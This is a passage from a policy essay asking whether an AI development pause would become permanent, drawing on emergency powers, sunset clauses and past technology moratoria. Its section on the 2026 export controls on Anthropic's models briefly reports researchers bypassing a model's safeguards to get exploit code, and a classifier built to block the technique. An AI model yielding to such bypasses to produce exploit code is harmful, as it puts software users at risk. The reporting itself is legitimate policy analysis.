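Only a court, Lutnick or his superiors could end the suspension. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, but Lutnick had set no test for lifting the order as a whole. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him what the criteria were and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed the 2018 Act required. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary.

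The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested several other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. The dispute also had a political background, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing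 to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The controls lasted 18 days and ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

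Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in return, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. In his letter, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk and Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of present and future models, and report malicious activity. Because he had announced no criteria beforehand, outsiders cannot tell how much the classifier and the promises each mattered.

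Both sides had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public and was losing the use of its best products while its rivals kept theirs. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to relent, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in an industry the administration wanted to promote. These pressures mattered more than the formal rules on expiry. Lutnick's order ended in less than three weeks, although it would have stayed in force unless lifted. Carter's emergency has lasted more than four decades because it has been renewed each year before it could expire.

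An industry-wide pause would create less of this pressure, because no laboratory would lose customers to another. A leading company might even welcome a rule that stopped its competitors from catching up. But all the laboratories would pay for staff and data centres they could not fully use, and they could lobby together.

The suspension could have lasted much longer with a different exit condition. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick, and said that applying the standard behind the order to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Lutnick had required such a model before lifting the suspension, he would have made a temporary restriction effectively permanent.

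### What remained

The restriction ended completely and created no new agency, but the government kept the power it had claimed. In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government.

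Trump had set up that process in an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before its release and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of export controls makes the process compulsory in practice. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

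Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, more computing power for testing and dedicated staff for joint research. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a fair and transparent law, but the government became involved without such a law.

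This is close to what Higgs would predict, because the visible measure went away while the authority behind it grew. Part of that authority may be moving into published rules. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule covers computing hardware, not models like Fable, so it does not settle whether Lutnick's order was lawful. But it extends export controls to some remote use, and companies can read it before they are accused of breaking it.

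Some critics take the episode as evidence against pauses in general. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* cites it as a sign that capability has spread too widely to stop, since rival systems could already reproduce the flaw. That is a good argument against restricting one company's model over an ability its competitors also sell, but it applies much less to a pause on all of the most advanced systems, which would cover those competitors too. The more worrying precedent for such a pause is that one official could impose and lift the restriction by private letter, because a government with that power could also exempt the companies it liked.

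## France after 2015 and the pandemic emergencies of 2020

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. He used a 1955 law, written for the war in Algeria, which lets a government declare an emergency for only 12 days and requires a new statute for any extension. France already had the rule that some members of the US Congress want, under which an emergency lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it. The French parliament voted to continue this one six times, and it lasted almost two years.

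### How a 12-day emergency became permanent law

During the emergency, the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Prefects, who represent the central government in each part of the country, could ban demonstrations and order searches at any hour without a judge's approval. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches.

| Date of statute | New end date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
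| 20 November 2015 | 26 February 2016 | One week after the attacks |
| 19 February 2016 | 26 May 2016 | No new attack on the same scale |
| 20 May 2016 | 26 July 2016 | European football championship and Tour de France |
| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 | One week after an attack in Nice |
| 19 December 2016 | 15 July 2017 | Presidential and parliamentary elections ahead |
| 11 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a new security law |

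The emergency nearly ended in the summer of 2016. The May extension had dropped the power to search homes, and on 14 July Hollande announced that he would let the emergency lapse later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then restored the search power and extended the emergency by six months.

Deputies did not always pay the extensions much attention. The National Assembly approved the first by 551 votes to 6, but the third by 46 to 20, with only about one deputy in nine voting for or against. Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Before the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015, they put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest, arguing that the police were too busy with the terrorist threat to handle violent protests as well. The Conseil d'État, the highest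 administrative court, let the house arrests stand. It had affirmed that emergency measures required the strictest review, but Johnson reports in *Permanent Emergency* that judges often applied a lower standard.

Emmanuel Macron, who became president in May 2017, ended the emergency and replaced it with a security law. The law kept four of the emergency powers, mostly in a narrower form:

- Prefects can set up a perimeter around an event and have people searched as they enter.
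- Prefects can close a place of worship for up to six months if its preaching incites terrorism.
- The interior minister can forbid a suspect to leave a town and require daily visits to the police, for up to a year in total.
- Prefects can have a home searched, but a judge must approve the search first.

The law contained a sunset clause under which all four powers would expire at the end of 2020 unless parliament acted, although Johnson describes them as permanent from 2017. As that date approached, the government said the pandemic had left too little time for a proper debate, and parliament extended the powers to 31 July 2021. A law of 30 July 2021 then made all four permanent, one day before they would have expired. The Constitutional Council struck out a provision that would have let the minister monitor some released prisoners for two years instead of one, but left the rest.

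The emergency itself ended on schedule, but four of its powers are now ordinary law.

### Normalisation

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in 2003 that this should be expected. Constitutions assume that a society can tell emergencies from normal times and limit exceptional powers to emergencies. Gross thought that this distinction erodes over time, a process usually called normalisation. Crises overlap or drag on, so there is never a clear moment to give the powers up. Officials find the powers convenient and begin to use them for ordinary problems. Each measure also changes what people regard as extreme. A government that can already order house arrest can present a curfew as a small step, and the next government starts from there. This resembles Higgs's ratchet, but Gross focused mainly on how courts and the public come to see the law.

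France normalised its emergency by keeping some of the powers after it ended. A country can also normalise an emergency by never ending it. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948, and Johnson describes how its parliament came to renew the emergency routinely while governments used the powers for matters unrelated to security.

Johnson blames constitutional design, arguing that drafters take great care over how an emergency begins and far too little over how it ends. This explanation fits Israel better than France, where every extension had an end date and needed a vote, and even the successor law had an expiry date. Counting the votes of 2020 and 2021, the French parliament had eight chances to let the powers lapse, and it kept them each time, probably because most deputies and many voters wanted to keep them.

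That suggests a defence of what France did. If a threat is lasting, a permanent law that requires a judge's warrant may be better than an emergency power that doesn't. The emergency may not have caused the law either, since Britain introduced comparable controls on terrorism suspects without declaring an emergency. Gross's argument is strongest where a power spreads beyond its original purpose, as it did with the climate activists. The equivalent in an AI pause would be inspectors getting access to data centres to find forbidden training runs, and their governments later using that access to look for dissidents or trade secrets.

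### How many pandemic emergencies ended

The COVID-19 pandemic gives a fairer test than a famous case like France, because it reached nearly every country within a few months and researchers recorded the emergencies as governments declared them. *State of Emergency* reports that 99 countries were under a declared emergency in early May 2020. The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* reports that governments declared as many emergencies in the first wave as in the previous decade.

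International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, followed 166 countries. Its *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022) reports that 59 percent of them, or about 98, had declared some kind of emergency. By March 2022, 20 percent had kept their first emergency in force and another 44 percent had declared a further one. Together these figures exceed 59 percent, so they must be shares of the countries that declared an emergency. On that reading, about 20 countries had never ended their first emergency, about 43 had ended it and declared another, and about 35 had ended it and not declared another.

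Roughly four in five countries ended their first pandemic emergency within two years, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that emergency authorities do not dissolve. More than half of those countries then declared another. Many had a good reason, because the virus came back in waves, but by the winter of 2021–22 the number of emergencies no longer followed the number of infections. The 20 or so first emergencies that continued were not necessarily permanent either. Italy, the first country to declare one, ended it on 31 March 2022.

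Legal status is also a poor guide to what governments did. International IDEA found that most of the countries where civil liberties declined the most had declared no emergency. Turkey declared none, but it relied on a public health law about 90 years old, took measures with a doubtful legal basis, and used the pandemic as an excuse to repress opponents and journalists. South Korea also declared no emergency, but it had a modern infectious disease law, revised after the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Botswana declared an emergency, which its parliament debated on live television, renewed every six months and let expire in September 2021. The country's auditor general later found the measures justified. A count of months under emergency rule would make Botswana look much worse than Turkey.

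In March 2020 France's parliament created a separate "state of health emergency", again with an expiry date. It postponed that date more than once, then let the scheme expire in the summer of 2022, a year after making the terrorism powers permanent. The health rules had restricted almost everybody, and by 2022 vaccines had visibly reduced the danger. The terrorism powers affected few people, and no government could announce that terrorism was over. An AI pause would have many influential opponents, as the health emergency did, but, as with terrorism, there would be no obvious moment when the danger had passed.

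### Britain and Hungary

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, after a few days in Parliament. Among other things, it let officials detain people who might be infectious and ban gatherings. Most of its provisions were set to expire after two years, and every six months the House of Commons voted on whether to keep them. The government dropped some provisions early, and most of the others expired on schedule in March 2022. Parliament extended a few for some months and permanently allowed court hearings by video link.

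The expiry mattered less than it seemed, because ministers had imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. That act has no expiry date and is still in force. Britain gave up its temporary powers fairly easily, partly because it had permanent powers to do many of the same things.

Hungary did nearly the opposite. Its constitution provides for a "state of danger", in which the government can override acts of parliament by decree. Viktor Orbán's government declared one in March 2020, ended it that June and declared another in November. A minister promised that year that the special powers would end "sooner than in most European countries", according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). In May 2022, shortly before the second state of danger ran out, Orbán's parliamentary majority amended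 the constitution to allow one because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government immediately declared a third, citing the war in Ukraine.

Hungary's government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees over six years, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group. Many had little to do with the virus or the war. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists one that stopped banks from removing cash machines and another that gave the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. In 2025 the Constitutional Court dealt with 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the substance. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped 15 because the disputed rule was no longer in force.

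Hungary's emergencies also had expiry dates, but Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats in parliament and could extend them whenever it liked. Even Ackerman's escalator, with the illustrative majorities given earlier, would have stopped the coalition only once an extension required a three-quarters majority.

An election ended Hungary's state of danger. After Péter Magyar's Tisza party won in 2026, Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to the end of May, because about 160 decrees still in force would otherwise become invalid overnight. The government refused, and the state of danger expired on 13 May. By then the new parliament had voted, at its first sitting on 9 May, to turn the decrees into ordinary law. Some were harmless, such as a pause in loan repayments for farmers hit by frost, but others controlled fuel prices and profit margins. According to the European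 Commission, the previous majority had already turned most of its emergency measures into statutes.

Magyar called the end of rule by decree a return to "normality" (Euronews, 2026). He had campaigned against Orbán and had no attachment to the decrees, but farmers, shops and drivers had come to depend on them. Ending an AI pause abruptly could cause a similar problem if insurers, chip makers and foreign governments had come to rely on its rules. Those who set up the pause might avoid this by deciding in advance which rules would end at once and which would continue for a fixed period.

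Hungary has a second emergency, over migration, which began in March 2016. Magyar's government extended it in September 2026 until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) says the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. The emergency allows the police to send people who break the rules on entry or residence back to Serbia without examining their cases individually, according to Pester Lloyd's *UNHCR kritisiert Ungarns Verlängerung des Notstands* (2026). Like most of the people affected by America's oldest emergencies, these migrants cannot vote in the country that renews the emergency.

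### Which constitutions invite misuse

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have looked for constitutional features associated with the misuse of emergency powers. Their 2018 paper, *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, compares countries using an index of six elements. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent, and which events justify it. The other three concern what the government may do once it has declared one, including whether it may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press. Each element scores between 0 and 1, and a country's index is the average.

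In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali looked for governments that broke their own constitutions. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it in force past the maximum term. Of 853 declarations, 115 were unlawful, or about 13 percent. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. Among the 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more common in countries whose constitutions list many grounds for an emergency, which is a little surprising, since a long list should make it easier to stay within the law. Countries with two-chamber parliaments also did worse than those with one chamber.

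The pandemic changed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law raised the risk. Democracies may have behaved badly under pressure, or their constitutions may forbid more, so that a government closing churches and schools in a hurry is more likely to break a rule. Unlawful behaviour was again more common where emergency provisions were permissive.

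Bjørnskov and Voigt also tested whether emergency powers help in natural disasters, using data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. After adjusting for the number of people affected, the country's income and its type of government, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. They suspect that governments use such powers for their own purposes instead of for rescue work. However, the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves caused the extra deaths, the effect should have been larger when governments had declared an emergency and could use them. Countries with permissive constitutions may instead be worse governed in ways that the data do not capture.

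The most important question for an AI pause is how long emergencies last, and the research on this is of limited help. A chapter of *State of Emergency* follows 850 emergencies and finds that a fair share of countries return to their earlier position very quickly, while others take a long time or may never do so. But it measures the recovery of civil liberties and the quality of institutions, not whether particular powers survive, so a country could recover its old score while keeping some emergency powers as ordinary law. The figure of 115 unlawful emergencies doesn't show how long emergencies last either, because it combines overstaying with other violations and leaves out emergencies that a parliament lawfully extends for years, as the French parliament did.

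### Are the reviews real?

Legislators often do not look closely at an expiring law before deciding whether to renew it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, studied terrorism and COVID-19 laws and found that sunset clauses often failed both to keep measures temporary and to produce a serious review. Renewal debates can be short and poorly attended, and legislators may lack good information about how the law has worked. A sunset clause can even weaken the initial scrutiny, because legislators who expect a later review question the law less before passing it.

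The votes on the Coronavirus Act fit this description. In September 2020 the Commons debated the first renewal for 90 minutes, could only accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, and kept them by 330 votes to 24. It approved the second renewal by 484 to 76 and the third, in October 2021, without a recorded vote. None of these six-monthly reviews ended the act. Most of it expired at the two-year limit, when ministers chose not to ask for a general extension. They might have asked for one if the epidemic had been worse.

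An older British law shows how long routine renewal can continue. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days. The act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years, until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of its powers permanent.

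Sponsors sometimes put an expiry date on a law they want to be permanent. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to end in 2010, but according to Molloy and colleagues, their Republican backers began attacking the expiry date almost as soon as the law passed. Temporary tax cuts look cheaper under congressional budget rules, so an expiry date can help them pass.

Sunset clauses have a better record in routine administration. Since 2003, Australian regulations have expired after ten years unless they are exempt or the government defers the date, and a review found that the system worked well overall. Most of these regulations are obscure, and few politicians risk blame for letting one expire. A minister who let a terrorism law lapse could be blamed if an attack followed. Politicians who voted to end an AI pause would run the same kind of risk.

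Molloy and colleagues chose their cases because the laws were controversial, so their work cannot show how often sunset clauses fail in general. Still, they sensibly propose that the law require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes. An AI pause would particularly need such a reviewer, because the people who know most about the danger would work either for the laboratories, which would want the pause to end, or for the agency whose existence depended on the pause.

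## Two research moratoria that were lifted and two moratoria that became lasting bans

Matthew Barnett, a critic who expects an AI pause to become permanent, divided technology moratoria into those that end quickly and those that later become indefinite legal bans in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He put the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function virus research in the first group. He put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the moratoria on human cloning and heritable human gene editing in the second. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law in a way that delayed it by more than ten years and had no fixed end date.

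Barnett meant this as a rough division. A handful of famous cases is too few to establish how often moratoria last, but they can show who ended a pause, or failed to, and why. He is wrong about the nuclear test moratorium, which collapsed. The ban on commercial whaling, which he does not mention, fits his second type better.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses.

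In July 1974 eleven scientists, including several pioneers of recombinant DNA research, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA, and they placed no limits on much of the field. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

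The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew when the question would come up again. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

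About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They still knew very little about the danger, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". But they had found that they could reduce the risk without measuring it, by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most work should resume under one of four levels of containment. The lowest level required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out.

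The general pause had lasted seven months. Conference participants kept a narrower pause on experiments they thought no existing laboratory could contain, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

### How the rules loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a bacterial strain so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later wrote that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar had made it harder to find out how large the risks were. An AI pause could cause the same problem if it stopped researchers from building the systems they needed to study.

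The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for changing them. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that proposals to relax the rules may therefore have looked like attempts to break them. Under revised guidelines, in force from the start of 1979, anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an advisory committee debated it in public, and the NIH director then decided.

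After that, the rules loosened quickly (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In January 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to make the remaining guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a compromise that eased them further but kept them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding.

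Researchers obeyed largely because NIH could cut off their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. He lost some of his NIH support, and for three years he had trouble getting more.

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. One proposal was for a total moratorium until the risks had been assessed. None of the bills passed, partly because members disagreed about how far to trust scientists. Fredrickson argued for guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law. He was probably right, because if Congress had written the containment levels into law, it might have had to pass another law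 for each change NIH made between 1979 and 1982.

Walters estimates that the pause and the guidelines together delayed the field by two or three years at most. The delay looks unnecessary in hindsight because the research turned out to pose no unusual danger, but nobody could have known that in 1974. The case is weaker evidence about what happens when the fears behind a pause are justified.

### The committee that stayed

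The 1974 letter asked NIH for a committee to study the hazards and draft rules, and NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. The committee had essentially finished that work by about 1982. Some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish it, but Fredrickson kept it because he thought it reassured the public.

In the mid-1980s the committee took on a new task, reviewing case by case doctors' plans to treat disease by putting working genes into patients. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to terminate the committee and leave approvals to the Food and Drug Administration (Federal Register, 1996). The American Society for Microbiology and others objected, partly because the committee met in public and the FDA did not, and the committee survived again.

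In 2019 NIH replaced the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee with NExTRAC, which advised on new biotechnologies in general. Under its charter, posted on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, the new committee would end after two years unless NIH renewed it. In May 2025 its members were told by email that it was closing, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* lists it as founded in 1974 and terminated in 2025. The closure may not have been final, because in September 2025 NIH announced in *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) that it was re-establishing the committee.

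A body created for a seven-month pause therefore lasted, in one form or another, for half a century. This is about as clear an example of a persistent institution as supporters of the permanence argument could find. But the successor committee had up to 25 part-time members, the equivalent of one and a half staff and a budget of roughly $440,000 a year. It could advise the director of NIH but could not compel anybody. Its lack of power makes it a weaker example of an emergency authority that failed to dissolve.

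### The pause on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function experiments that worry governments make a virus or other microbe more dangerous to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded to the outcry in January 2012 with a voluntary pause, which they planned to last 60 days but ended a year later.

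In October 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had money for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. The pause affected roughly 20 projects, and NIH soon exempted several of them.

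The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, a board of outside advisers made recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause. The study had not settled how dangerous the research was, but officials could end the pause because doing so required a policy they could adopt themselves, not a scientific finding.

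Even so, they needed more than three years to write rules for a few laboratories. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar exit condition but would cover a much larger industry.

The restrictions have since returned. In 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order also provided for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States, at least until the new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy.

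The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Because the suspension depended on the new policy, it continued. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy indefinitely bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or defeat a vaccine, if the consequences for society could be serious. Scientists can still get federal money for work that only might lead to such an outcome, once a new independent body has reviewed it. Institutions that fail to recognise and report forbidden work could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy mostly does not cover privately funded research, and according to its text, stopping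 that research would take new legislation.

Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has already flagged stay suspended until agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. NIH gives agencies 120 days for the guidance, so CIDRAP expected implementation in mid-November 2026 (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy itself allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. The suspension doesn't end automatically on either date, so slow officials could prolong it again.

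Microbiologists object that the definitions are too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training, and not risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

In 2023, Barnett had good reason to list this pause among those that had ended. The change was mostly political, because many people came to suspect that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Recombinant DNA research had no comparable disaster, real or suspected, after its pause. An AI pause that ended on schedule could also return after an accident, perhaps in a stricter form.

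### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, a body of member states founded under a 1946 treaty, voted in July 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had nearly wiped out the blue whale and several other species, and the commission's earlier quotas had failed to protect them. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions.

The commission set the catch limits at zero without formally making the ban permanent. It promised to keep the limits under review on the best scientific advice, and undertook to assess their effects by 1990 and consider other limits. But the zero limits had no expiry date, so they would stay in place unless the commission changed them.

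Changing them takes three-quarters of the members who vote for or against. The original decision narrowly met that threshold, with 78 percent, and slightly more than a quarter of the votes can now block any change. Under Ackerman's escalator, the ban's supporters would instead need a larger majority each time they renewed it.

In 2006, supporters of whaling won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect. In 2018, Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling and lost 41 to 27. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes to pass.

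The scientific review took place but ran longer than planned. By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had a cautious method for calculating how many whales a stock could lose to whaling, and they thought some minke whale stocks were large. The commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted the method but would not use it until members had agreed on inspections. The inspection talks broke down in the following decade.

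Supporters of whaling see this as changing the conditions for ending the moratorium, and they are partly right. Inspections were a reasonable demand, since Soviet whalers had hidden enormous illegal catches for years. But several governments had come to oppose all commercial whaling because they thought it cruel, and they would have objected however many minke whales there were. The 1982 decision set no population size at which whaling could resume, so these governments never had to say that they had changed the conditions.

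The commission could not force its members to comply. A member that objected to the decision in time was exempt from it, and Norway used its exemption to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but kept killing whales under an exception for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for that exception. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

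The moratorium has still cut commercial catches from tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s to roughly a thousand or fewer. It has lasted partly because most countries no longer wanted whale oil or meat, so they gave up little by obeying. It has also lasted even though a few countries ignored it, because their catches did not threaten most species, whereas an AI pause might collapse if even one country ignored it.

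The whaling ban has lasted four decades without a world authority, which complicates the permanence argument that such an authority makes a pause permanent. Avoiding a world authority would therefore not be enough to keep an AI pause temporary if its founders copied the commission's voting rule.

### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a recent decision to let German reactors run longer. The next day her government said that the seven oldest reactors would shut down while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted. Parliament voted in June to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022, and the last three shut on 15 April 2023.

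Germany's plan to give up nuclear power predated the pause, though Barnett uses this case to illustrate how a temporary pause can be extended until it becomes part of such a plan. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new nuclear plants and gave each existing one a fixed amount of electricity still to produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition kept that law but extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010. She suspended the extension only a few months later.

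The moratorium therefore returned Germany to roughly its earlier timetable, but it also closed eight reactors at once and gave Merkel's own party a reason to abandon the extension. Without Fukushima, a later government might have reversed the extension anyway, or extended the reactors' lives again.

The safety review gave little reason for the closures. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that the plants were in several respects better protected than Fukushima, although some could not withstand the crash of a large aircraft. A separate ethics commission then recommended closing all of them within a decade. Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the remaining risk because the accident had happened in a technically advanced country. She was also under pressure from voters. In late March, the Greens had won enough seats to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a rich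 state that her party had governed for almost 60 years.

The companies that owned the reactors had money and good lawyers, but their court victories did not reopen the plants. Judges ruled in 2013 that the state of Hesse had carried out the moratorium unlawfully at one plant. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out but found that the companies deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

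By then it was hard to turn back. The companies had planned their fuel, staff and maintenance around the closing dates and had begun dismantling older plants. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running only three and a half months longer. An AI laboratory that kept its chips and researchers could restart much more easily. If a long pause led companies to sell their data centres or let their teams go, resuming would become more expensive every year and fewer people would ask for it.

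### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests covered underground tests as well as those above ground, and it broke down two years before the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Barnett instead describes it as a halt to above-ground tests that the treaty later made law.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Each had made its own promise to stop, with no written agreement and no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

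On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, with about two days' warning. It had prepared in secret, and it exploded more than 50 devices in roughly two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. Nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. President Kennedy said that the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

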